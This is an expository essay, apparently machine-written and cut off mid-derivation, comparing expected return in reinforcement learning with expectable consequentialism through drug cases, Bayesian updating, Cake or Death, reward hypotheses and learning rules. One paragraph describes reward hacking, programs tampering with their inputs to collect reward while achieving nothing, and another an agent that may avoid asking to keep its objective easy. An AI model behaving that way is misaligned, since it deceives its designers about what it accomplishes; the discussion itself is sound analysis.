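# Expected return in reinforcement learning as a form of expectable consequentialism

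## Expectable consequences and expected return

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which an act's rightness depends only on its consequences. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. Both rank an agent's options by their outcomes, which the agent usually cannot know in advance. The standard solution in both is to multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. Some writers conclude that reinforcement learning already puts a form of consequentialism into practice. Whether they are right depends on whose probabilities are used and on who, if anyone, calculates the sum. Philosophers and computer scientists use different terms for these things.

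### Which consequences count

On the simplest view, *actual-consequence consequentialism*, the right act is the one whose consequences are in fact best. Suppose a man gives $100 to a charity called Malaria Aid, and the charity turns out to spread malaria. On this view he acted wrongly, even though the group deceived everyone, including the consumer watchdog whose website vouched for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives this example, along with an alternative for people who find the verdict too harsh. On *expectable consequentialism*, the right act is the one whose reasonably expectable consequences are best. The donor had good reason to expect that his money would fight malaria, so on this view he acted rightly.

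"Reasonably expectable" refers to an estimate that the agent could have made, whether or not he made it. Suppose a canvasser for Tuberculosis Aid offers a householder a pamphlet that sets out the group's evil plans on page 2. The householder never opens it. He assumes that the group fights tuberculosis, but he doesn't care about that and gives nothing. A careful reader of the pamphlet would also have given nothing, so by the expectable standard his selfish act was, oddly, right. *Reasonable consequentialism* also requires the agent to have reached a reasonable estimate of the consequences before acting. The householder had not done so, and so on this view he did not act rightly.

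Few versions of consequentialism have standard names, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy coined most of those it uses (it calls the actual-consequence view "Plain Consequentialism"). Portmore's *Consequentialism* calls the view "objective" if it ranks outcomes by actual value and "subjective" if it ranks them by expected value. "Subjective" can mislead, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* usually uses it for theories about the consequences an agent foresaw or intended, which may differ from those she had reason to expect.

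*Expectable value* is the probability-weighted value of an act's outcomes, where the probabilities are *epistemic*, meaning that they are determined by the agent's evidence rather than her opinions. Suppose a machine tosses a coin so precisely that it comes up heads every time, and its user knows only that the machine always gives heads or always gives tails. The objective chance of heads is 100%, but its epistemic probability for the user is 50%, because her evidence supports neither side over the other.

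An agent's beliefs can differ from what her evidence supports, so an act can be judged against the facts, her beliefs or her evidence. Derek Parfit defined a sense of "wrong" for each standard in *On What Matters*, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out his definitions. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

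A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference between judging an act by what the agent believed and judging it by the evidence the agent had. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger, and they fall ill. He didn't notice the rot, but he would have if he had paid attention. If the standard is what Bob believed, he did nothing wrong, and his carelessness is what excuses him. Expectable consequentialism uses the evidence in front of him as the standard, so it counts his act as wrong. Actual-consequence consequentialism uses the facts.

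### Jackson's drug case

The facts and the evidence favor the same action in Bob's kitchen, but they cannot in a case the philosopher Frank Jackson described in 1991. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, traces the case's structure to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will certainly give partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and the doctor has no evidence about which is which. Let partial relief be worth 8, a complete cure 10, and death −100.

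The expectable value of an act *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes O, of Pr(O | *a*) × V(O), where Pr(O | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the act and V(O) is its value. Drug A has only one possible outcome, so its expectable value is that outcome's value, 8. The expectable value of drug B is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and drug C has the same expectable value.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expectable value |
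| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

The doctor should prescribe A on the evidence, and the margin is wide enough that A would still be the best choice if partial relief were worth nothing. Whatever the facts are, one of the other drugs scores 10 against A's 8, so she should never prescribe A if the facts are the standard. She knows that A is not the best drug, but she is still right to prescribe it.

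The case therefore shows that the act with the greatest expectable value need not be the one most likely to be best. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of being best, and A has no chance. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, makes this point in a footnote to his own version of the case. Expectable value depends on how good or bad the outcomes are as well as on how likely each act is to be best. Portmore gives a parallel case about a hundred miners trapped in one of two shafts. Closing one floodgate is certain to save ninety of them. Closing either of the other two has an even chance of saving all or none, so the expected number saved is fifty.

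All three standards differ if we add one detail to the case. Suppose that C is in fact the cure, but the doctor has convinced herself, without any grounds, that the cure is B. The right choice is then C according to the facts, B according to her beliefs, and A according to her evidence.

Feldman doubts that expected utility (his term for the weighted sum) gives utilitarians what they want from it. Many of them turn to it because nobody can tell which act will turn out best, and they think a moral theory ought to be usable. But to work out an expected utility, he replies, the doctor must list every alternative, and one website he consulted had at least 24,000 prescription drugs. She must then list every possible outcome of each alternative and give each outcome a value and a probability, which is harder than working out which act will turn out best.

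The usual answer is that the formula is meant as a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and not as a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers don't calculate with them. Feldman points out that if a criterion needn't be usable, then the actual-consequence criterion was fine as it stood.

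A better reply comes from Michael Zimmerman, the defender of expectable value whom Smith criticises. He adopted expectable value because the drug case shows that a person sometimes ought not to do what is actually best, not because it was convenient. Smith objects that the view is plausible only because it can guide agents who lack information, and that nobody would have a reason to invoke it if everyone were omniscient. That is true, but it does little harm to the view. An omniscient doctor's evidence includes which drug cures, so expectable and actual value are the same for her. The two standards differ only for agents who don't know everything, and in the drug case the evidence-based standard gives the answer a sane doctor would give. Feldman's objection still applies to anyone who recommends the formula as a method to follow at the bedside.

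### State, reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* acts on an *environment* in steps. At each step, the environment is in some *state* s and the agent takes an *action* a. The agent then receives a number, the *reward* r, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. A run of steps from start to finish is an *episode*. When the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier, researchers call the problem a Markov decision process.

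What counts is the reward over the whole episode. The *return* from step t onward is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Here the traditional consequentialist parts company with the engineer, since for someone who wants the greatest total happiness it does not matter whether the happiness comes today or next year.

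The designer of a reinforcement learning system chooses its rewards, and the algorithm will run on whatever rewards it receives, such as points in a video game or a doctor's scores for her patients' health. Consequentialism by itself similarly leaves open which outcomes are good.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems it is often a neural network. Given a policy, two functions describe how well things can be expected to go:

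Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

E stands for the expectation, the probability-weighted average over everything that may happen when the agent follows π. The state value Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Vπ(s) is the average of Qπ(s, a) over the actions, weighted by the probability of each action under π.

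The small π indicates that an action's value depends on how the agent will behave afterwards. A bold opening move, for example, may have a higher Q under a policy that follows it up well than under one that doesn't. An *optimal* policy has the highest expected return attainable from every state, and its values are usually written V* and Q*. In any state, the optimal choice is an action with the highest Q*. In most real problems nobody knows these expectations, so the system has to estimate them from the returns it has observed, and its estimates can be wrong.

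### The doctor's choice as a one-step problem

The drug case can be written as a one-step reinforcement learning problem. It has two possible states, "B cures" and "C cures", and three actions, one for each drug. After one action, the agent receives the reward given in the table for that state and drug, and the episode ends. The return therefore equals the reward, discounting has no effect, and there is no later behaviour for π to describe.

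If the doctor could see the state, she would prescribe the treatment with the highest Q-value. In the state "B cures", Q is 8 for A, 10 for B and −100 for C, so she would prescribe B. In the other state she would prescribe C and also get 10. An optimal policy over states therefore never prescribes A, which restates in different notation the fact-relative conclusion that prescribing A is wrong.

But she cannot see the state. What she has is an *observation*, the patient's symptoms and whatever her manuals contain, and it is the same in both states. Problems of this sort are *partially observable*. All the observations and actions so far in an episode make up the agent's *history*, h, and a policy for such an agent has to choose on the basis of h, since h is all that the agent has to go on. To get from a history to probabilities over the hidden state, one starts from a *prior*, the probabilities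 before any observation, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(s | h) = P(h | s) × P(s) / P(h)

For histories that include the agent's own actions, P(h | s) is the probability of the observations given those actions. The resulting probability of each state given the history is the *posterior*. In a one-step problem, the value of an action given the history is the average of its rewards in the possible states, weighted by the posterior. The doctor's posterior is one half for each state, so Q(h, A) = 8 and Q(h, B) = Q(h, C) = −45. These are the expectable values in the last column of the table. Her highest expected reward is 8, compared with 10 for a doctor who sees the state, so knowing the state would be worth 2 to her.

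Expected return averages over two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance in the environment, where the same action in the same state may lead to different results. The other is ignorance of the state, as with the coin machine. In the drug case, each drug's effect is settled, so the whole gap between 8 and 10 comes from ignorance of the state.

New evidence can change which drug the doctor should prescribe. Suppose she runs a laboratory test that identifies the curative drug correctly nine times in ten, and it indicates B. Her posterior for "B cures" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected value of B is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, still well below A's 8, so she should keep prescribing A even though B is very probably the cure. B becomes the better choice only when its probability of being the cure exceeds 108/110, or about 98.2%. If a second, independent test also indicates B, the posterior rises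 to 0.81/0.82, about 98.8%, and the expected value of B to roughly 8.66, so she should prescribe B. If the second test indicates C instead, the posterior falls back to 0.5 and A is again the best choice.

Because testing takes time, its value depends on the discount factor. The two tests agree with probability 0.82, so a doctor who plans to run both and then prescribe the better drug can expect 0.82 × 8.66 + 0.18 × 8, or about 8.54. If each test takes one step and earns no reward itself, that figure is multiplied by γ². Testing then beats prescribing A at once if γ = 0.99, which gives 8.37, but not if γ = 0.95, which gives 7.71.

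The Philosophers' Magazine article raises a difficulty for claims about what a person ought to do "given only" her evidence, because no world contains just those few facts and some further fact could always change the verdict. Bayes' rule avoids this difficulty because the prior spreads probability over all the remaining possibilities in the model, and "given h" means averaging over them. But the result then depends heavily on the prior. A doctor who starts out 99% sure, on no grounds, that B is the cure will compute an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 for B and prescribe it. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has maximised expected return relative to her beliefs rather than to her evidence. A posterior meets the evidence-relative standard only if the prior and the assumed reliability of the observations were reasonable.

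## The claim that reinforcement learning is already consequentialist

In the drug case, the action with the highest expected reward was also the right act under expectable consequentialism, because each term in the reward calculation had a counterpart in the moral one. The claim that reinforcement learning is already a kind of consequentialism generalises from cases like this one, pairing the terms as follows.

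| Reinforcement learning | Consequentialism |
| --- | --- |
| Reward | The good in an outcome |
| Return | The total good of an act's consequences |
| Expectation | The agent's uncertainty about the consequences |
| Maximising expected return | Acting rightly |

The strongest form of the claim is that reinforcement learning and expectable consequentialism are the same theory in two notations. Suppose that a designer sets every reward equal to the moral value of what happens at that step, that the discount factor is 1, and that the probabilities are the ones the agent's evidence supports. The expected return of an action then equals its expectable value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected return always acts rightly by the expectable standard. This follows from the definitions, but people can dispute whether real systems meet the suppositions.

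### Roff's argument

Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that reinforcement learning brings "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism" with it. Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that defines the good as everyone's well-being. The hedonistic version equates well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain, and the act version judges each act by its own consequences rather than by whether it follows a useful rule.

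Roff begins with a passage from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which says that rewards come first, because values are only predictions of reward, but that an agent makes its decisions based on values. She finds the same two layers in utilitarianism. It avoids circularity by defining the good as something non-moral, such as pleasure, and acts are then judged by how much of it they will bring. In both theories, the agent also can't decide what counts as reward or good, and is supposed to maximise it.

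In the dispute over actual and foreseeable consequences, Roff sides with the foreseeable ones, since people can't know the actual ones before they act. She thinks this view fits reinforcement learning both conceptually and mathematically. The agent uses its current expected utility and estimates of the value of future states, and it corrects those estimates once it observes the actual results.

This is the right version of consequentialism to compare with reinforcement learning, since an algorithm that had access to actual consequences in advance would not need value functions. But Roff gets one detail wrong by describing the agent as calculating the probability of maximising its reward. As the drug case showed, this is a different quantity from expected reward.

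She also considers the objection that the "utility" of utility functions is not the "utility" of utilitarians. She answers that the concept John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in their theory of rational choice goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. This shared origin doesn't settle the matter, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility can represent any sufficiently orderly set of preferences, including a sadist's.

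### Cake or Death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, propose an agent that should maximise a single "true" ethical utility function but does not know what it is. They make that function part of the hidden state of a partially observable problem, so the agent learns about ethics from observations, as the doctor in the drug case learns about drugs from a laboratory test.

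Their first example, "Cake or Death", comes from Stuart Armstrong. The agent is unsure whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In the state "cake", baking earns a reward of 1. In the state "death", killing earns 3. Every other combination earns 0. The agent can also ask a companion which action is ethical, which costs nothing and reveals the state. If the two states are equally likely and there is no discounting, the three obvious policies have these expected returns:

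| Policy | Expected return |
| --- | --- |
| Bake at once | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

Asking first is therefore optimal. It may not be in the design that Armstrong had examined, where the agent maximises a mixture of the possible utility functions, weighted by its current beliefs about which one is true. Such an agent can foresee that an answer would change the mixture and lead it to act in ways that score badly by its current one, so it may prefer not to ask. Abel and his co-authors keep the objective fixed and let only the agent's expectations about it change, so their agent can't make its task easier by staying ignorant.

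The table's middle row is uncomfortable because an agent with no one to ask would kill, since 1.5 is more than 0.5. Two choices by the designers produce that ranking. The first is the prior, because nobody has evidence that supports even odds that killing is the ethical option. An agent that starts from those odds maximises expected value relative to its beliefs, not its evidence. The second is the 3 to 1 ratio of values. Jackson's doctor knows how good each outcome is but not which drug will produce it, whereas this agent knows what its actions will do but not which results are good. It therefore has to average over rival views of the good, which requires a scale for comparing them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that such an average gives a theory undue weight if its values happen to be expressed in smaller units, which make the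 numbers larger. If the designers had valued an ethical cake at 10, baking at once would be worth 5 and killing still only 1.5.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, criticise the example on other grounds. They grant that the reward function used by Abel and his co-authors represents morality, which at least makes it meaningful to call the agent's behaviour moral. But they object that the resulting moral theory is very odd, because in the state "death" killing three people is the morally best thing to do. They compare the agent to one that is unsure whether self-interest requires it to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, asks, and does whatever it is told. They also argue that asking first is only one of the morally optimal policies, and that it is moral only by accident. The agent selects it because it maximises expected reward, which in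 their view has little to do with whether a policy is morally good or right.

The complaint about oddness has some force, although a state in a model need only be something the agent can't yet rule out. The complaint about accident is weaker because it assumes that a policy is right if it does best in the actual state. In the state "cake", baking at once does as well as asking, so both are right by that standard. An expectable consequentialist replies that an agent that bakes without asking has been lucky, and that asking is right because of the expectation over the two states. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection therefore works against someone who judges by the facts, but not against the expectable version of the comparison.

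### Objective, standard and procedure

People who call reinforcement learning consequentialist can mean at least three things. They may mean its *training objective*, since the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected return in training. They may be proposing a *standard* for judging actions, on which an action is right if no available alternative has a higher expected return. Or they may be describing a *procedure*, in which the agent estimates the return of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

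Any one of these can be present without the others. Teachers may drill a pupil with the objective of raising exam marks, and the pupil may acquire good habits without ever thinking about marks. A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a handwritten formula follows the procedure without any training. A commentator can hold a beginner's move to a strict standard even if the beginner picked it at random.

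Roff treats the standard and the procedure as inseparable. She argues that attempts to separate them tend to fail, and her main example is rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that do the most good when people generally follow them. When breaking a rule would do more good, the rule utilitarian must either break it, and so return to judging single acts, or follow it anyway, which critics call rule worship. But this shows at most that a rule can't replace the standard, not that everyone who accepts the standard has to calculate.

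By definition, reinforcement learning trains agents with the objective of maximizing expected return. The definition doesn't settle whether trained agents calculate expected return when they choose actions, which depends on how they work internally. Whether expected return is a standard of right action depends on what the reward represents.

### Whose good the reward is

Textbooks often describe the reward as the agent's own, something it wants and tries to get. For illustration, Knoks and Slavkovik take these descriptions at face value, so that the reward function represents the agent's self-interest. An action in a given state is good for the agent if its reward is positive and bad if it is negative. It is right in terms of self-interest if it belongs to the optimal policy. An action can therefore be bad in itself but right overall, like a painful visit to the dentist. Morality has the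 same structure but needs its own reward function, because what is best for an agent may be morally bad.

On this reading, reinforcement learning resembles egoism more than utilitarianism. In Roff's illustration, a utilitarian with options x, y and z works out that y will give *her* the most pleasure and chooses it, as a hedonistic egoist would. A utilitarian would add up the pleasure of everyone the choice affects, as Roff says elsewhere in the paper. A program that maximises its reward does what a utilitarian would do only if somebody has built everyone's well-being into the reward.

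Reinforcement learning need not be read as self-interested either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rewards based on the agent's own preferences from rewards based on the preferences of a designer, who wants a separate learner to pursue them. The second case is the usual one in practice, and the reward then records what the designer wants, whether or not that is anyone's well-being.

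This also limits another of Roff's parallels. Programs sometimes collect reward in ways their designers never intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Some could tamper with their own inputs to receive high reward while achieving nothing. Roff compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any pleasant experience he liked. A consistent hedonist would have to plug into it. If hedonism is true, the man in the machine really has the good he was after, whereas a designer whose program has tampered with its inputs does not have the good she was after, which is why she calls it a hack. If the reward simply were the good, as in the table of matching terms, no way of collecting it could count as a hack.

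Knoks and Slavkovik add that a reward is a single number, whereas ordinary reasons are of different kinds. A cigarette gives a smoker pleasure but damages his lungs, and a run is unpleasant but good for his health. Giving each action one number hides these different reasons behind a total. A hedonist loses nothing by this, because she recognises only one kind of good. A consequentialist who values several things can use a single number only if she is willing to say how much of one is worth how much of another.

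### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. If it were true without restriction, any view about which outcomes are best would fit into the framework. Bowling and colleagues worked out what has to be the case for it to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or over lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities. Four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

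- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

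Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u over histories whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same way. We can then define the reward for each step as the utility of the history after the step minus the utility of the history before it, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the most recent observation and action.

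To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write τ for a single step and τ·h for the history that begins with τ and continues with h. The five conditions together are equivalent to the existence of a reward r and a discount γ(τ) between 0 and 1 such that

u(τ·h) = r(τ) + γ(τ) × u(h)

Putting the same step before two different histories therefore multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(τ). The step can shrink or eliminate a preference between the histories, but not reverse it.

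Ordinary morality has many such reversals. Suppose a woman has $10 and could give it to Ann or to a stranger who needs it more. It would be better to give it to the stranger, but if she has promised it to Ann, many people would say it is better to give it to Ann. Promising reverses the preference, which would require a negative γ(τ), so no Markov reward over those steps expresses this view. The usual fix is to include a record of the promise in the agent's observations and reward the agent for giving Ann the money when the record is there. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) reports the related result that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward expresses the task, although an efficient algorithm can determine whether such a reward exists and construct it if it does.

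The older conditions also exclude some moral views. Someone who thinks that justice and mercy sometimes can't be ranked against each other rejects completeness. Someone who thinks that no number of cured headaches could make up for a death rejects continuity, because she would refuse even the smallest risk of a death in exchange for a cure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. Many consequentialists would accept that restriction, but consequentialism doesn't require them to.

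The same mathematics also weakens the claim in another way. Histories contain actions as well as results, so a reward can penalise a type of action as such. Ecoffet and Lehman represent deontological theories, which judge acts by rules, with the same kind of numerical function they use for utilitarianism. A designer who thinks lying is wrong can attach a penalty of 1,000 to every lie. So having a reward function does not by itself make an agent consequentialist. But the agent still sums its rewards, so without discounting it would tell one lie now to avoid telling two later, which a strict deontologist would refuse to do.

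### Discounting and risk

When rewards represent something moral, the discount factor is a moral assumption. With γ = 0.99 and one step a day, a death a year from now counts for about 2.6% as much as a death today. Ecoffet and Lehman note that different ways of discounting imply different views about how much to prioritize the present over the future. They avoid the issue in their own experiments by using short episodes and setting γ to 1.

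Engineers use a discount factor below 1 for practical rather than ethical reasons, because it keeps the return finite when a task has no end and often makes learning more stable. A consequentialist can accept the factor if it represents the probability that the process will continue. If there is a 1% chance each day that the process will stop and nothing further will come of it, a daily factor of 0.99 belongs in the expectation anyway. Otherwise, discounting expresses a preference for earlier goods, which traditional consequentialists reject.

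Discounting can also change whether an agent kills. Suppose the agent in "Cake or Death" is 90% sure that killing is ethical, and that asking takes one step. Killing at once has an expected return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Asking first is worth γ × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3), or 2.8γ. An agent that doesn't discount will ask first. With γ = 0.95, asking is worth only 2.66, so the agent kills without asking.

Maximising an expectation also makes the agent indifferent to risk in the amount of reward. Suppose one rescue plan is certain to save 49 people out of 100, and another has an even chance of saving all or none. If the reward is the number of people saved, the gamble has the higher expected reward, 50 against 49. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which argues against David Silver and his co-authors, quotes them as saying that a single reward signal can also represent risk-averse utilities. It can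 in this example, because if the reward is the square root of the number saved, the certain plan has an expected reward of 7 and the gamble 5.

It is less simple over many steps. An agent that received the square root at each step would earn 100 for saving a hundred people one at a time but only 10 for saving them all at once. The designer has to reward the increase in the square root of the running total instead, so the agent must observe that total. This is a small, manageable case of the history-dependent reward from the previous section.

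Maximizing expected return cannot reproduce some kinds of caution, whatever the reward. Suppose a planner would rather save 30 people for certain than take an 80% chance of saving 45, but would rather have a 20% chance of saving 45 than a 25% chance of saving 30. Many people find both choices sensible. The second pair of options is the first pair with a three-in-four chance of saving nobody mixed into each, so the planner violates the independence axiom. If saving nobody has utility 0, the first choice requires u(30) to be greater than 0.8 × u(45), and the second requires it to be smaller. A consequentialist who defends both choices must stop ranking acts by the probability-weighted sum of their utilities. She could still say that the right act is the one with the best expectable consequences, and use some other rule to decide which those are.

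### Who started the fire

Returns also leave out who caused an outcome, and Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, thinks this leads to plainly wrong behaviour. Albert is deciding whether to camp in a dry forest. A safe site is worth 10 to him, and an unsafe one that is easier to reach is worth 20. A campfire at the unsafe site will burn down the forest, which is worth −100. But a pyromaniac will burn the forest down whatever Albert does. The totals are −100 for not camping, −90 for the safe site and −80 for the unsafe one, so an agent that maximises reward camps at the unsafe site. Herlau used ordinary Q-learning, a standard method of estimating action values, to train fifty agents on a version of the problem, and they learned to burn down the forest.

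His remedy is to change the reward. Under the definition of causation he uses, the campfire is a cause of the forest fire even though the forest would have burned anyway, because if the pyromaniac did nothing, there would be a fire only if Albert camped unsafely. The agent's blame for a cause depends on how much its actions hastened that cause, compared with postponing it as long as possible. In one setting, the blame was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. The new reward subtracts 100 times the highest blame figure. With this penalty, the unsafe site is worth about −79 and the safe one nearly 10, and the agents learned to camp safely.

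A consequentialist can answer that Albert's choice looks wrong mainly because we don't believe the story. Nobody in his position would be certain that the pyromaniac will burn the forest. Let q be the probability that the forest burns even if Albert is careful. The safe site has an expected value of 10 − 100q, against −80 for the unsafe one, so it is the better choice unless q is above 0.9. The time before the forest burns also has no value in the story. In Herlau's simulation, the pyromaniac has a one-in-ten chance of striking at each step, so a careful camper leaves the forest standing for about ten more steps on average. If each of those steps were worth even slightly more than 1, the safe site would again be the better choice.

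If the fire is certain and its timing doesn't matter, the consequentialist has to accept that the unsafe site is the right choice. She can add that Albert may still deserve blame, since a man willing to start forest fires will do great harm on most other occasions. Some readers will find this unsatisfying, but that is an objection to consequentialism and gives no reason to deny that reinforcement learning resembles it. Ecoffet and Lehman observe that utilitarians often regard causing a harm and failing to prevent it as equally wrong.

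Herlau's modified agent is harder to classify, because it still maximises expected return but its reward embodies a principle about not causing harm. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) classified many such systems in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review of work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning. They counted a paper as deontological if it set out social norms and then optimised a utility function built on them. They counted a paper as consequentialist if it mentioned no explicit rules or norms, though they kept separate categories for virtue ethics, values supplied by human experts, and a few unspecified cases. Most of the papers didn't state their ethical assumptions, and a paper could be counted as consequentialist for that reason, so the eleven papers in that category are poor evidence that researchers have adopted the theory.

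## How observed outcomes become estimates of expected value

The doctor in the drug case could calculate that drug B was worth −45 because she knew the odds. A reinforcement learning system usually starts without the odds and receives only actual results. A patient who takes B either lives, for a reward of 10, or dies, for a reward of −100, so no single treatment earns −45. A system that judged each prescription by its own result would be using the actual-consequence standard, and it would count half the prescriptions of B as right. But learning algorithms average results over episodes that look alike to the learner, and this average approximates the expected return given what the learner can observe. The comparison with expectable consequentialism is persuasive because of this averaging.

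### Why the best prediction is an average

Suppose a program has to predict the return G with a single number c, and its penalty is the squared error, (G − c)². Let m be the mean of G. The average penalty is then

E[(G − c)²] = E[(G − m)²] + (m − c)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the return, which does not depend on c. The second term is zero if c equals m and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is the mean. If the program receives some input x before it predicts, it can use a different c for each x, and the same argument applies within each group of episodes that share an x. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is therefore E[G | x], the *conditional mean*.

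Suppose 100 patients with the same symptoms take drug B, which cures 50 (a reward of 10 each) and kills 50 (a reward of −100 each). Their average reward is (50 × 10 − 50 × 100)/100 = −45. Predicting −45 for every patient gives an error of 55 each time, for a mean squared error of 3,025. Predicting 10 is exactly right for half the patients but wrong by 110 for the rest, for a higher mean squared error of 6,050.

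Squaring the error makes the mean the best prediction. If the penalty were the plain size of the error, the best prediction would be the median. With 51 cures and 49 deaths, drug B has a median reward of 10, so a program trained that way would recommend it over drug A, which is worth 8, even though B's mean reward is −43.9. The designer's choice of error measure therefore determines whether the system estimates expectable value.

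### Monte Carlo estimation

A program doesn't need to store every result to compute an average. It can keep one number per state and move it a little after each episode:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old value of V(s), and α is the *step size*, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo estimation. If α is 1/n at the nth visit to a state, V(s) is the plain average of the returns so far from that state. The same rule works for an action value Q(s, a).

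With a constant step size the estimate is a weighted average that favours recent results. Take α = 0.1 and an initial estimate of 0 for drug B. The first patient recovers:

0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1

The second dies:

1 + 0.1 × (−100 − 1) = −9.1

If the death had come first, the estimate would have gone to −10 and then to −8. The order matters because the latest result has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the initial value the remaining 0.81. After 100 patients the initial value has almost no weight left, but the estimate keeps moving around −45 with a standard deviation of about 12.6. The plain average of 100 results has a standard deviation of 5.5, which keeps shrinking as more results come in. Engineers often accept the extra noise because a constant step size lets the estimate follow a changing environment.

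### Learning from other estimates

A Monte Carlo learner has to wait for the end of the episode before it can update anything. *Temporal-difference learning* updates after a single step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state. The estimate for s′ stands in for all the rewards still to come, so the program updates one estimate towards a target that contains another, which is called *bootstrapping*. This is justified because true values satisfy Vπ(s) = E[r + γVπ(s′)], which means that the expected return from now on is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected return after that.

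Suppose a village clinic refers a patient to a hospital that treats everyone with drug B. The estimate for the hospital is −45, based on a hundred earlier patients, and the estimate for the clinic is still 0. This patient recovers. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, a Monte Carlo update raises the clinic's estimate to 1. A temporal-difference update, made as soon as the patient arrives at the hospital, lowers it to −4.5 instead.

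The second figure is more accurate if referred patients do about as well as the hospital's other patients, because it draws on a hundred cases instead of one. But suppose villagers tolerate the drug unusually well, and the hospital's records don't show where a patient came from. The bootstrapped estimate will then approach the average for all hospital patients, however many villagers the clinic refers, while the Monte Carlo estimate will approach the correct value for villagers. Bootstrapping makes better use of limited data, but it relies on the state description containing everything relevant to what happens next.

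State values alone don't tell an agent what to do, since it would also need to know which action leads to which state. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis avoided this problem by learning action values directly. His method, *Q-learning*, uses the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

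Suppose the laboratory test that is right nine times in ten indicates B, so that drugs A, B and C are worth 8, −1 and −89. The trainee who ran the test prescribes C as an experiment and kills the patient, for a return of −100. The estimate for running the test was 0, the test itself earns nothing, and there is no discounting. A Monte Carlo update with α = 0.1 lowers the estimate to −10. Q-learning uses the maximum value among the drugs, 8, as its target and raises the estimate to 0.8. In Q-learning, the death counts against prescribing C but not against testing. Q-learning can therefore estimate the value of acting well later while the learner is still acting badly, although taking a maximum over noisy values tends to make its estimates too high.

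### The policy gradient

Many systems adjust the policy itself and need no action values. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and J for its expected return. In a one-step problem J is the sum of π(a)Q(a) over the actions. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which small changes to θ raise J fastest. Since ∇π(a) equals π(a)∇ln π(a),

∇J = Σ π(a) Q(a) ∇ln π(a) = E[G ∇ln π(a)]

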